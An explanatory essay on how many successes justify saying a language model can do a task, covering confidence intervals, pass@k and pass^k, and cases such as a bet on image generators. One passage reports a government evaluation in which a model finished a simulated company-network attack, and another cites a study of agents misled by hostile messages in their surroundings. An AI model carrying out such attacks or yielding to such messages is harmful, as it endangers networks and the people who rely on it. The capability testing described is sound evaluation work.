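# What success rate shows that a language model can do a task

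## What a success rate shows and what a threshold adds

A language model is a computer program that writes text one fragment at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next fragment and, in most uses, picks one partly at random. Developers, safety researchers and governments want to know what these models can do, such as write a working program, rebook a flight or break into a network. The usual test is to give a model a set of problems and publish the percentage it solves. Because of the random picks, a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next, even when the wording is identical. Its success rate on a single problem is therefore often between 0 and 100 percent, and people who accept the same rate still disagree about whether the model can do the task.

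Suppose a model attempts the same logic puzzle five times, starting fresh each time, and solves it three times. One person says the model can solve the puzzle, since it produced three correct solutions without being given them. Another replies that people almost never fail at this puzzle, and that nobody would say a colleague who got it wrong two times in five can do it. They agree on the count but disagree about how often a model has to succeed before we say it "can" do the task, and about whether people are the right comparison.

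An item is one problem, such as this puzzle. An attempt is one complete run of the model on an item, from prompt to final answer. The success rate is the share of attempts that succeed, either on one item or averaged over many. The observed rate is the share measured in the attempts actually made, here 60%. The true rate is the share the model would settle at if the attempts went on indefinitely, and it can't be observed directly. A capability claim is a statement that a model can do a task, as distinct from a report of how often it did. A threshold is the success rate, or the number of successes, at which someone agrees to make that claim.

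More attempts bring the observed success rate closer to the true rate, but whoever claims that the model can do the task still has to choose a threshold, based on what they want the claim for.

### What a capability claim leaves open

Someone who says "the model can write short Python functions" hasn't specified the test items, the prompt, the number of attempts, the threshold or the comparison.

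The success rate can be close to 0% or close to 100% depending on which items are chosen. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) tested Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing programs, on 164 hand-written programming problems. For three of these problems, all short Python functions, they printed the chance that a single attempt passes the automatic tests. The chance was 0.9 for a function that adds one to every number in a list, 0.17 for one that sums the odd numbers in even positions, and 0.005 for one that undoes a simple scrambling of a string. A user who wanted nine functions like the easiest of these for every one like the hardest would see success about 81% of the time, compared with about 9% for a user who wanted the reverse mix.

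Software engineers call such a mix of requests an operational profile. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025) argue that a score on a benchmark (a fixed collection of items with a scoring rule) cannot stand in for reliability, because users may bring quite different items in different proportions. They define reliability as software engineers do, as the probability of failure-free operation over a stated number of future tasks under a stated profile. Here the word has the narrower sense usual in the debate about what models can do, which is how consistently a model succeeds when someone repeats the same item or an equivalent one.

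The prompt is the text that sets the problem. Other settings include the tools the model may use and the temperature, a number that controls how strongly the model's random picks favour the most likely fragments. All of these affect the success rate, and their effect depends on what is being measured. For one mid-sized model, Chen and colleagues found that a temperature of 0.2 gave the best rate on a single attempt, while 0.8 gave the best chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to perform as well as it can, through prompts, tools or training. A tuned prompt is one that someone has revised after seeing results, to raise the success rate. Its effect is usually checked on held-out items, which were not used in the tuning. Whether the model or the prompt's writer deserves credit for success under a tuned prompt is a separate dispute.

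A model that solves a puzzle in three of five attempts has also solved it within five tries, but the two descriptions could seem to be about different models. Reports often omit the threshold, although some measures include one. For example, a model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes at a stated success rate. The same model has a shorter horizon at 80% than at 50%.

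The comparison is easy to overlook because each reader supplies their own. Blind guessing on a multiple-choice item with four options succeeds 25% of the time, so a success rate of 30% is almost no evidence of ability, while the same rate on problems that require an original proof is considerable evidence. The second person in the puzzle dispute compares the model with people. That comparison needs a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on the same items under stated conditions. So far, the claim that people "almost never fail" is only an impression.

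### How often a model passes each rule

How much does the choice of threshold matter? For a single item, a little arithmetic answers this exactly, provided that the attempts are independent. Each must start afresh, with no memory of the ones before. If the true success rate is *p*, the chance of exactly *c* successes in *n* attempts is

C(*n*, *c*) × *p*^*c* × (1 − *p*)^(*n* − *c*),

where C(*n*, *c*) is the number of ways to choose *c* things out of *n*. Adding up the counts that satisfy a rule gives the chance that a model passes it. The table does this for four rules and three models, and its last column gives the true rate at which a model has an even chance of passing.

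| Rule for saying "it can" | True rate 10% | True rate 50% | True rate 90% | Even chance of passing at a true rate of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 success in 10 | 65% | 99.9% | about 100% | about 7% |
| At least 5 successes in 10 | 0.2% | 62% | 99.99% | about 45% |
| 10 successes in 10 | about 0% | 0.1% | 35% | about 93% |
| At least 3 successes in 5 | 0.9% | 50% | 99% | 50% |

In ten attempts at a task, a model with a 10% success rate has about a two-in-three chance of succeeding at least once, and a model with a 90% success rate has about the same chance of failing at least once. Someone who requires only one success in ten and someone who requires all ten will therefore disagree about nearly every model between those two rates, even when they look at the same ten attempts.

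A middle rule, such as requiring at least five successes in ten attempts, almost never confuses a model that succeeds 10% of the time with one that succeeds 90% of the time. But when a model's true rate is near 50%, the verdict is close to a coin toss. At exactly 50%, the model has a 62% chance of passing, rather than 50%, because exactly five successes count as a pass.

The person who accepted three successes in five may simply have looked at the result and found it good enough, without having set a minimum. According to the last column, their rule has its even point at a true rate of 50% if they required at least three successes, 31% if two would have been enough, and 13% if one would have been. People seldom set a minimum before they see the results, and afterwards it is hard to say what they would have chosen.

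More attempts make the rule of one half more reliable. A model with a true success rate of 40% has a 37% chance of succeeding at least 5 times in 10, but only about a 3% chance of succeeding at least 50 times in 100. Under the two extreme rules, more attempts change the true rate a model needs for an even chance of passing. That rate is 0.7% for "at least once in 100" and 99.3% for "100 out of 100". "It has done it" and "it does it every time" are therefore not definite standards unless the number of attempts is specified.

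### How little a few attempts establish

All of this took the true rate as known. In practice a tester has only the count and has to reason backwards from it.

The standard tool is the 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of many repetitions. For counts of successes, the Clopper–Pearson interval is an exact version, which captures the true rate at least 95% of the time. Its lower end is the true rate at which a count as high as the one observed, or higher, would occur 2.5% of the time. Its upper end is the true rate at which a count that low or lower would be equally rare. The Wilson interval is an approximation and is usually somewhat narrower.

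| Observed successes | Exact 95% interval for the true rate | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 10 | 0–31% | 0–28% |
| 1 of 10 | 0.3–45% | 2–40% |
| 3 of 5 | 15–95% | 23–88% |
| 5 of 10 | 19–81% | 24–76% |
| 10 of 10 | 69–100% | 72–100% |

A few attempts leave a model's true success rate very uncertain. Solving a puzzle in three of five attempts is compatible with a true rate of 20% and also with one of 90%. Even ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate of 70%.

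Many evaluations use a cruder formula, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, with the observed rate in place of *p*. It relies on the central limit theorem, under which averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. For three successes in five it gives 17% to 103%. For ten out of ten it gives an interval of zero width at 100%, which implies that no uncertainty remains after ten attempts. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked how often such intervals contain the true rate by simulating 80,000 sets of results with known true success rates and between 3 and 100 data points each. Even at 100 data points, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. They regard the exact interval as safe but wider than necessary, and recommend Wilson's interval or a Bayesian one, which starts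 from a spread of possible true rates and updates it on the results. Their data points were different items with one attempt each, but the arithmetic is the same for repeated attempts at a single item.

Part of the disagreement over the puzzle therefore comes from a shortage of data, which more attempts would fix. If the model solved the puzzle 60 times in 100, the exact interval would run from about 50% to 70%, and nobody could then claim that its true rate was 20% or 90%. But someone who thinks that people almost never fail would be no closer to saying that the model can do it, and someone who thought three solutions were enough would hardly have needed the other 95 attempts.

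The views also differ in how much evidence they need. One success is enough to show that a true rate is above zero, provided it didn't come from a lucky guess or a faulty grader, but showing that the rate is very high takes a long unbroken run. A model with a true rate of 90% has slightly less than a 5% chance of succeeding 29 times in a row, so a claim of "better than 90%" needs a run of about that length. A claim of "better than 99%" needs a run of 299. Showing that a true rate is very low is just as hard, since ten failures in ten attempts are still consistent with a true rate of 30%.

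### At least once, and every time

Two measures put the extreme views into numbers. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of *k* attempts at an item succeeds, and pass^k (read "pass hat k") is the probability that all *k* succeed. For independent attempts with true rate *p*,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*  and  pass^k = *p*^*k*.

With *k* = 1, pass@k and pass^k both equal the ordinary success rate. If a model sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, pass@k rises towards 100% and pass^k falls towards zero as *k* grows. At a true success rate of 60% and *k* = 5, pass@k is 99% and pass^k is 8%.

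The two measures come from different kinds of work. Programmers can run automatic tests on several candidate programs and keep one that passes, so a single success in the batch is useful. *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations, introduced pass^k for work in which the customer gets one conversation and expects it to go right. Each item, including the records in the shop's database, stays the same across attempts, so all the variation comes from random sampling in the simulated customer's messages and the model's replies.

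Estimating either measure from data takes some care, because the obvious method gives a biased answer. The obvious method is to put the observed rate into the formula. Chen and colleagues showed that this goes wrong for pass@k and gave the estimator that most researchers now use. If a model succeeded in *c* out of *n* attempts, then

estimate of pass@k = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*).

The fraction is the share of all groups of *k* attempts, drawn from the *n* on record, that contain no success. The matching estimate of pass^k is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of groups in which every attempt succeeded.

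Five attempts at the puzzle form ten pairs. Two attempts failed, so one pair consists of two failures, and the estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 1/10, or 90%. Three attempts succeeded, so three pairs consist of two successes, and the estimate of pass^2 is 3/10, or 30%. Putting the observed 60% into the formulas would have given 84% for pass@2 and 36% for pass^2.

The gap arises because the observed rate is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and these errors no longer cancel on average when the rate is raised to a power. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) explain this for pass^k in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*. Overestimates of *p* raise *p*^*k* by more than underestimates of the same size lower it, so using the observed rate as *p* overestimates pass^k on average. For pass@k, underestimates of *p* have the larger effect, so the same method gives a result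 that is too low on average.

An unbiased estimate is right on average over many repetitions, but it can be far off in any one of them. For pass@3, the formula returns 100% from the same five attempts only because two failures cannot fill a group of three. Milletarì and Kundu point out that if a model has no successes, its estimated pass@k is zero for every *k*, but this does not show that its true rate is zero. The solution is to run many more attempts than *k*. Chen and colleagues ran 200 attempts on each problem to estimate pass@k for *k* up to 100.

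### Attempts and items

So far we have considered a single puzzle, but a published success rate is nearly always an average over many items. The average doesn't show how often the model succeeds on each item, which matters to both sides of the dispute.

Suppose two models both average 50% over the same hundred items. The first solves fifty items on every attempt and never solves the other fifty, so its pass@5 (at least one success in five attempts) and pass^5 (success on all five) are both 50%. The second solves each item half the time, so its pass@5 is 97% and its pass^5 is 3%. Someone who requires one success and someone who requires success every time would agree about the first model, but disagree about whether the second can do nearly all of the items or nearly none.

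*Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (Lia and Dipta, 2026) illustrates this point with a hand-made example. The paper studies what happens to agents, meaning models that act through software tools, when their surroundings contain misleading messages and faulty tools. In the example, a model attempts each of ten items four times. At first it solves nine items on every attempt and the tenth on none, for a success rate of 90%. Then something in its surroundings changes and the rate falls to 60%, or 24 successes in 40 attempts. Those 24 successes can be distributed across the items in different ways. Lia and Dipta call the share of items solved on all four attempts the floor and the share solved at least once the ceiling. The last two columns below apply the estimators for *k* = 2 to their example.

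| Where the 24 successes lie | Success rate | Floor | Ceiling | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six items on all four attempts, four items never | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Six items three times each, three items twice each, one item never | 60% | 0% | 90% | 85% | 35% |
| Three items on all four attempts, two items three times, three items twice, two items never | 60% | 30% | 80% | 75% | 45% |

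In the top row, the model always fails three items and succeeds on the rest as consistently as before. In the middle row, it sometimes succeeds on every item but no longer succeeds every time on any of them. Lia and Dipta describe the top row as a drop in capability and the middle row as a drop in reliability. The distinction is useful, but it counts a model as capable of an item if it succeeds at least once in four attempts. Someone who requires success every time would say that the model in the middle row can no longer do any of the items. Real models also differ in how consistently they succeed. Among the 13 models that Lia and Dipta ran four times on each item, the gap between floor and ceiling on ordinary tasks was 9 points for the strongest and 57 points for the weakest.

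Four attempts are also too few to take "always" and "never" literally. An item with a true success rate of 84% has an even chance of being solved all four times, and an item with a true rate of 16% has an even chance of never being solved. More attempts at the same items can only lower the share solved every time and raise the share solved at least once.

The correct pass@k for a set of problems is the average of each problem's pass@k. For the three Codex problems, with single-attempt chances of 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005, pass@10 is 63%, since ten attempts almost guarantee a success on the easiest problem and barely help with the hardest. Averaging the single-attempt chances first gives 36%, and a model that succeeded 36% of the time on every problem would have a pass@10 of 99%, which is too high. The same shortcut makes pass^10, the chance that all ten attempts succeed, too low. It gives practically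 zero, but the correct figure is 12%, nearly all of it from the easiest problem.

There is a second reason to keep attempts and items apart, and it concerns how much a large number of runs really shows. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), which tests agents on business tasks, used 507 tasks with 20 attempts at each. That is more than ten thousand runs, but only 507 tasks. Milletarì and Kundu write down what follows. With *M* items drawn at random from a larger pool, and *N* attempts at each, the variance of the average success rate is

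(τ² + *w*/*N*) / *M*.

Here τ² measures how much the true rates differ from item to item, and *w* is the average of *p*(1 − *p*), which measures the randomness within an item. More attempts per item shrink only the term with *w*, while more items shrink both terms.

One simulation shows how counting repeated attempts at the same item as separate items understates the error. It used 20 items with true success rates anywhere between 0 and 100%, and 20 attempts at each. The average success rate was 48%. Treating the 400 attempts as 400 separate items gives a standard error (the typical size of the chance error) of 0.025, which would place the true average between about 43% and 53%. The correct standard error is 0.073, which widens the range to 34% to 63%. Unlimited attempts at the same 20 items would only lower the standard error to about 0.071, because a different draw of 20 items might have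 been easier or harder.

The right figure depends on the claim. For the model's performance on exactly these 20 items, the only uncertainty is the randomness within items, which contributes a standard error of 0.020 in the simulation. But people who say that a model can do a task nearly always mean more than the items on the test.

### Items that nobody tested

A claim that a model has a capability, such as addition, also covers tasks on which no one has tested it. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, by Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, examines when a finite number of tests can support such a claim. It defines a capability as a summary of a model's results over a whole family of tasks. The summary may be the average or the worst case, and whether a finite number of tests can support the claim depends on which is used.

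If the tester draws items at random from the pool that the claim is about, the model's average on the sample approaches its average on the pool as the sample grows, however the model works inside. About 385 items, with one attempt at each, are enough to estimate the average to within five percentage points either way. A claim that covers several pools, such as several kinds of user, can require more testing. In the worst case, results in one pool don't help predict results in another, so the tester has to test each separately, and ten pools take ten times as many items. Wu and colleagues prove that fewer items are needed when the pools overlap, because one well-chosen sample can then serve them all.

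For a claim of correctness on every item, however, they prove an impossibility result. Suppose the inputs are all strings of *n* binary digits, and a tester tries to estimate how many of them the model gets wrong, to within *M* either way. The tester can choose each question based on earlier answers but cannot look inside the model. If the number of questions times (2*M* + 1) is at most a quarter of the number of possible inputs, no testing method gets within *M* with a probability of two thirds for every model in the class they consider.

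The proof compares a model that is never wrong with one that is wrong only on a single unbroken block of 2*M* + 1 inputs, at a random place. A tester limited to that number of questions has at most a one in four chance of hitting the block. Otherwise, both models return the same correct answers, and whatever the tester reports will be off by more than *M* for one of them. The faulty model can be simple, because it only needs to check whether the input lies between two fixed numbers, and a small circuit of logic gates can do that.

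There are about 1.1 trillion possible sums of two numbers below about a million. If the model gets a hidden block of 1,001 of them wrong, a tester could test it on 270 million sums and still miss the block three times out of four.

How much this matters again depends on the threshold. The faulty adder is wrong on fewer than one sum in a billion, so it easily meets a threshold of 50% success or human accuracy, and an ordinary random sample would show that it does. The theorem matters only if "it can add" means that the adder has the rule and gets every sum right, which no amount of testing alone can show.

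The proof concerns simple logic circuits. Wu and colleagues expect something similar to hold for neural networks, including the kind behind language models, but they do not prove it. They also give an exception. A parity function reports whether the number of ones among certain digits of a string is odd or even. If a model is known to compute some parity function, but it computes the wrong one, it will give wrong answers on exactly half of all inputs. A test of twenty random inputs would then miss the fault only about once in a million times. So short a test is enough because the tester knows beforehand that any error means errors on half of all inputs. For a language model doing sums, a tester would have to find out whether its mistakes are spread out like this or concentrated in a small set of sums.

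## The view that one success in several attempts is enough

Under the most lenient of the usual thresholds, a model can do a task if it gets the task right at least once in several attempts. The corresponding measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts. Critics find this measure too generous because a model that fails nine times in ten can do well on it, but for some purposes one success is all that matters.

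### Where one success is enough

A blind guess can easily explain a right answer to a multiple-choice question, but it can hardly explain a long working program or a valid proof of a new theorem, because almost no text of that length works as a program or a proof. One such success therefore shows that the answer is within the model's reach. Some philosophers hold that doing a thing once implies being able to do it, but the argument here depends only on the weaker claim that the model, rather than chance, produced the answer.

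A single success can also be enough when a program can easily test each answer without making mistakes. The user can then run the model repeatedly and keep the first answer that passes, and the failed attempts only use computing time. If the model gets an item right half the time, the chance that seven independent attempts all fail is 1 in 128, so the user gets a correct answer 99.2% of the time. At a success rate of 10%, it takes 44 attempts to reach 99%. The success rate in these calculations must be the rate on the item itself, not an average over many items.

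Brown, Juravsky and colleagues tested this in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) using SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real software faults where each project's own tests check the repairs. An inexpensive model, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, fixed 15.9% of the faults with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best single-attempt system of the time fixed 43%. Even five attempts with the inexpensive model fixed more faults than one attempt with GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both stronger models, and cost less than a third as much. These models are now long out of date, but anyone with a cheap model and a good set of tests can still use repeated attempts in place of a stronger model.

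Even a low success rate on a dangerous task can be a concern. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a model may respond safely throughout a small trial and still give someone dangerous information once it handles billions of requests. If the chance is one in a million per request, a trial of 1,000 requests has a 99.9% chance of missing the behaviour, but a billion requests will produce about 1,000 cases. Jones and colleagues developed a way to use small tests to forecast such cases for up to about a thousand times as many requests as were tested.

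The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has made a capability claim on roughly this basis. One of its tests is a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that AISI thinks would take a person about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's model had finished all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts, which no earlier model had done. It completed 22 steps on average. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a later saved version of the same model finished in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second simulated network, which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10.

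AISI gives no confidence intervals for these counts. The exact 95% interval for the true success rate is 7% to 65% for three successes in ten and 26% to 88% for six in ten, so the two overlap a great deal. If both checkpoints had the same true rate and nine of their twenty attempts succeeded, chance would produce a split at least as uneven as three and six about 37% of the time. The counts on this network therefore don't establish that the newer checkpoint is better, although its success on the second network is further evidence that it is.

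This uncertainty doesn't matter to someone who requires only one success, because both intervals lie above zero. AISI concluded from the April result that the model is at least capable of attacking small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access to them. Someone who requires success half the time would have rejected that claim in April and accepted it in May. The lower threshold seems more sensible for whoever has to protect a network, because at a true success rate of 30%, an attacker who tries ten similar networks has a 97% chance of getting through at least one.

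That last figure assumes that earlier attempts don't affect later ones, which may not be true on real networks. AISI's simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm. Where defenders are watching, a failed attempt may warn them and make the next one less likely to succeed. The formula for pass@k then no longer applies, and the success rate on the first attempt matters much more.

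### A bet on one image in ten

People had to apply this rule in a 2022 bet about image generators, which turn written descriptions into pictures. The threshold works the same way for language models. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator at the time, was bad at compositionality, which here means putting the parts of a scene together as the description says. If someone asked for an astronaut holding a fox that wore lipstick, DALL-E 2 tended to put the lipstick on the astronaut. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, bet $100 that ordinary progress would fix this, against a commenter called Vitor, who thought it would take a real understanding of the world.

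They agreed on five prompts, each describing an odd scene in a particular style. One was for an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat, and another was for a child riding a llama with a bell on its tail. On 1 June 2025, the best available model would generate ten images for each prompt. Alexander would win if, on at least three of the five prompts, at least one of the ten images was correct in every detail.

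How good does a model have to be to win? Suppose each image has the same chance *p* of being correct, on every prompt. The chance that at least one of ten images is correct is

*q* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^10,

and the chance of managing this on at least three of five prompts is

10*q*^3(1 − *q*)^2 + 5*q*^4(1 − *q*) + *q*^5.

If *q* is one half, Alexander has an even chance of winning, because getting three or more prompts right is as likely as getting two or fewer. That happens when (1 − *p*)^10 equals one half, which gives a *p* of about 6.7%, or one correct image in fifteen. If *p* is 2%, his chance of winning is about 5%, and if *p* is 15%, it is about 94%.

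In September 2022, Alexander claimed victory in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*. He judged that Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and a farmer with a red basketball right, though he had asked for robots instead of people because Imagen did not produce images of people. He judged that PARTI, another Google model, had got two of the five prompts right. He added that it got a third right in its eleventh image, so it would also have won if the limit had been eleven images instead of ten.

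Alexander's readers objected, and Surge AI, a company that employs people to rate the output of AI models, asked ten raters to judge the Imagen pictures. Nine of the ten accepted the best cat picture. They split five to five on the best llama picture, because what looked like a bell might have been a globe. None thought the robot with the basketball looked like a farmer. Surge AI concluded that only the cat picture clearly met the terms of the bet and that the bet should stay open, and Alexander agreed to wait.

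The dispute was about whether particular pictures were correct. Judging the best of ten pictures makes such disputes matter more, because if a judge wrongly accepts one in fifteen bad pictures, a model that never succeeds has about a 50% chance of winning.

In January 2024, Surge AI judged a newer model, DALL-E 3, and this time gave a count for each prompt. The cat was right in nine of ten images, the farmer in two, and the llama, the fox and a raven with a key in its mouth in none. DALL-E 3 got 11 of 50 images right, or 22%, but fell short because they covered only two prompts. Three correct images would have been enough if each had been for a different prompt, and a model with a 22% chance of getting each image right, whatever the prompt, would have won more than 99% of the time. The 7% figure therefore holds only for a model that is about equally good at all five scenes, which DALL-E 3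 was not.

In July 2025, Alexander announced in Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that he had won. GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had drawn all five scenes correctly, each on the first try. The writer Gwern, whom both sides had accepted as judge, agreed. The table lists the verdicts over the course of the bet.

| Date of the images | Model | Judge | Prompts with a correct image |
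|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | Alexander | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | Surge AI | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | Surge AI | 2 of 5 |
| December 2024 | Imagen 3 | Alexander | 3 of 5 |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | Alexander and Gwern | 5 of 5 |

Getting all five scenes right on the first try is far stronger evidence than the bet required. Alexander seems to have later conceded that the bet's threshold was too low for what he wanted to show. He wrote that the judges had been right to dismiss the earlier models, which were getting some scenes right "by coincidence". But under the terms he proposed, a model that gets three scenes right by coincidence, in one of ten images each, wins the bet.

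Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, accepted that Alexander had won but disputed his conclusion. *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap* objects to Alexander's claim that the models had now come to "master" compositionality, which he had expressly avoided claiming for Imagen in 2022. The five prompts had been public for three years, so they may have entered the training data, and a developer can fix any known failure by adding examples of it. When Marcus asked GPT-4o for a new scene with five characters, including a bear with three heads and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels, it failed four times in a row. He found half a dozen such failures in under an hour and predicted that they would still be easy to find at the end of 2027.

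Four failures on that scene are weak evidence that the model can't draw it, because a model with a 10% success rate would fail four times in a row about two times in three. The bet allowed ten images. Marcus also reports that GPT-4o correctly drew a scientist in a nightclub holding a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top, which was not one of the five scenes. But his main argument is about the choice of test scenes, and more attempts at the same scenes would not answer it. Success on five known prompts shows only that the model can draw those five scenes. Showing the general skill would require testing a wide range of new scenes, and Alexander's own post includes a harder one that GPT-4o got wrong.

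### Guessing with enough attempts

With enough attempts, a model can guess a short answer by chance, whereas picking pixels at random would not produce a drawing of a raven with a key in its mouth even in ten million attempts. Brown and colleagues note that a model which gives every possible text some probability will eventually solve every problem if it has unlimited attempts. In their tests, Pythia-160M, a very small model, correctly answered 0.27% of the problems in a mathematics benchmark on one attempt. With 10,000 attempts at each problem, it answered 57% of them correctly at least once. On programming-contest problems, neither this model nor any of seven related models solved a single one in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the models had seen too little code in training. The difference is also consistent with guessing, since many mathematical answers are small whole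 numbers, while a working program is very hard to produce by chance.

In *Beyond Pass@k*, Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) tested a mid-sized model on probability problems whose answers take only 30 different values. With 8,192 attempts per problem, the model got every problem right at least once, a pass@k of 100%. Someone guessing blindly among the 30 values would have a 3% chance of being right on one attempt, 29% within ten and 97% within a hundred, so the perfect score is no evidence that the model can do the problems.

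A report can help readers judge the role of luck by publishing the score that blind guessing would get in the same number of attempts next to the model's score. This chance baseline is easy to calculate when the possible answers are known, but it tends to be too low because models don't guess blindly. A model that has understood half of a problem may narrow the answer down to a few likely numbers and then pick one. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) looks for such cases in competition mathematics by tracking how likely the model is to reach the right answer as its written reasoning proceeds. In some successful attempts, this likelihood jumps only near the end, which suggests a lucky guess. The paper finds that such attempts can inflate pass@k a great deal.

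Another reply is to limit *k*. Dragoi and colleagues define Cover@τ as the share of problems that a model solves with a success rate of at least τ, and prove that pass@k is a weighted average of Cover@τ over all values of τ from 0 to 1. The weight on each value is *k*(1 − τ)^(*k* − 1), and the average τ under these weights is 1/(*k* + 1). So using pass@10 is roughly like requiring a success rate of 9%, using pass@100 is like requiring 1%, and using pass@10,000 is like requiring 0.01%. Choosing *k* therefore still means choosing a minimum success rate, even for someone who accepts a single success.

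A sensible limit on attempts is the number someone would pay for. Dragoi and colleagues prefer to state the minimum success rate directly. On a harder set of mathematics problems, their model had an average success rate of 8%. It solved 15% of the problems at least once in five attempts, but only 1% at least four times in five. Reporting both figures is more informative than reporting a single pass@k, and raising the required rate soon excludes problems solved by random guessing.

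A third way to deal with guessing is to check the reasoning as well as the answer. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposed CoT-Pass@k, which counts an attempt as a success only if both the final answer and the written reasoning (the "chain of thought", or CoT) are correct. In practice, another language model has to judge the reasoning.

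Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether such judges check the reasoning. They took 720 correct solutions and damaged copies of them in fixed ways, for instance by changing one number in the middle of the reasoning or deleting its last quarter, while leaving the right answer in place. Three judges accepted 93%, 98% and 90% of the undamaged solutions, and 93%, 98% and 92% of those with a wrong number in the middle. Deleting the last quarter barely changed their verdicts either. A single wrong number might pass as a slip, but a judge should notice that a quarter of the argument is missing. The verdicts of the two larger judges depended mostly on whether the final answer was right and agreed with the reasoning.

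If judges assess the reasoning mainly by whether the answer is right, CoT-Pass@k should be close to ordinary pass@k, and for newer models it is. Taşaltı and colleagues found an average gap of 19.7 percentage points for an older generation of models and 4.1 points for a newer one. The small gap could mean that the newer models rarely guess, but given how the judges behaved, it is weak evidence for that.

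### Finding the right answer

The calculation with seven attempts assumed a perfect checker. Without one, a correct answer among mostly wrong ones is of little use to a user who can't tell which it is. Brown and colleagues measured the difference on the same mathematics benchmark with a stronger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Going from 100 attempts to 10,000 raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer from 82.9% to 98.44%. When they used standard methods to pick one answer per problem, such as taking the most common one, the largest improvement in the share of correct picks over the same range was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

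The gap is smaller for stronger models, but it doesn't disappear. *The Next Challenge for Agentic Cybersecurity* (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra four attempts at each of 262 tasks in reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions). The model fully solved 191 tasks every time, 69 only sometimes and 2 never. Someone with a perfect checker would therefore have a correct solution to 99% of the tasks, compared with 88% on average for someone who picked one of the four submissions at random. The paper suggests that future tests should make the model choose one of its four submissions before grading, to measure whether it can recognise a correct solution as well as produce one.

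Most checkers fall somewhere between perfect and useless. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer but also a share *f* of the wrong ones. If the model is right with probability *p*, the chance that an accepted answer is correct is

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*) × *f*).

The number of attempts doesn't appear in this formula. More attempts make it more likely that some answer passes the check, but they don't make a passing answer any more likely to be correct. With a success rate of 50% and a checker that accepts one in ten wrong answers, an accepted answer is correct 91% of the time, and the chance of ending up with a correct answer after seven attempts falls from 99.2% to about 91%. With a success rate of 10% and the same checker, an accepted answer is correct only 53% of the time.

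Running the checker several times and taking a majority vote may not help. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) gives an example in which the model is right 40% of the time and the checker accepts 90% of the correct answers. Most of the wrong answers are of a kind that the checker accepts three times out of four. With a single check, 56% of the accepted answers are correct. This falls to 50% with a majority vote over very many checks, because the checker then accepts nearly every wrong answer of that kind.

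Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found this ceiling in real programming tests. They let models retry short programming problems until a program passed the usual automatic tests, then ran much more thorough tests on the programs that passed. Weaker models more often wrote programs that passed the first set of tests and failed the second. Several could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o even with unlimited retries.

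The paper also examines how many attempts are worth making if a faulty program that passes the tests does some harm. The best number was often below ten, even when computing cost nothing, because problems that need many attempts are usually hard, and a program that passes the tests on a hard problem is more likely to be wrong. If a faulty program did much more harm than a correct one did good, the best number for some weak models was zero.

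### Open problems with a nearly perfect checker

Formal mathematics comes closest to meeting the conditions under which one success would be enough. A program can check every step of a proof written in Lean, a programming language for proofs. The model has to give the whole proof, so it can't succeed by guessing a final number. If the problem is also unsolved, the model can't have copied a complete solution from its training data.

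Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, introduced a benchmark of this kind in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (September 2026). The mathematician Thomas Bloom chose 68 unsolved questions associated with Paul Erdős, each important enough that a solution by a person would merit a paper in a leading journal. Five models made one attempt at each question, with at most $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

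In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom explain that OpenAI had not yet published prices for the model, so their software calculated its costs at an older model's prices, and every attempt ran with nearly twice the intended budget. In that run the model also solved problem 1, which Erdős had posed in 1931. The solution cost $405 at the true prices, $105 over the intended budget, so they left it out and the score was two instead of three.

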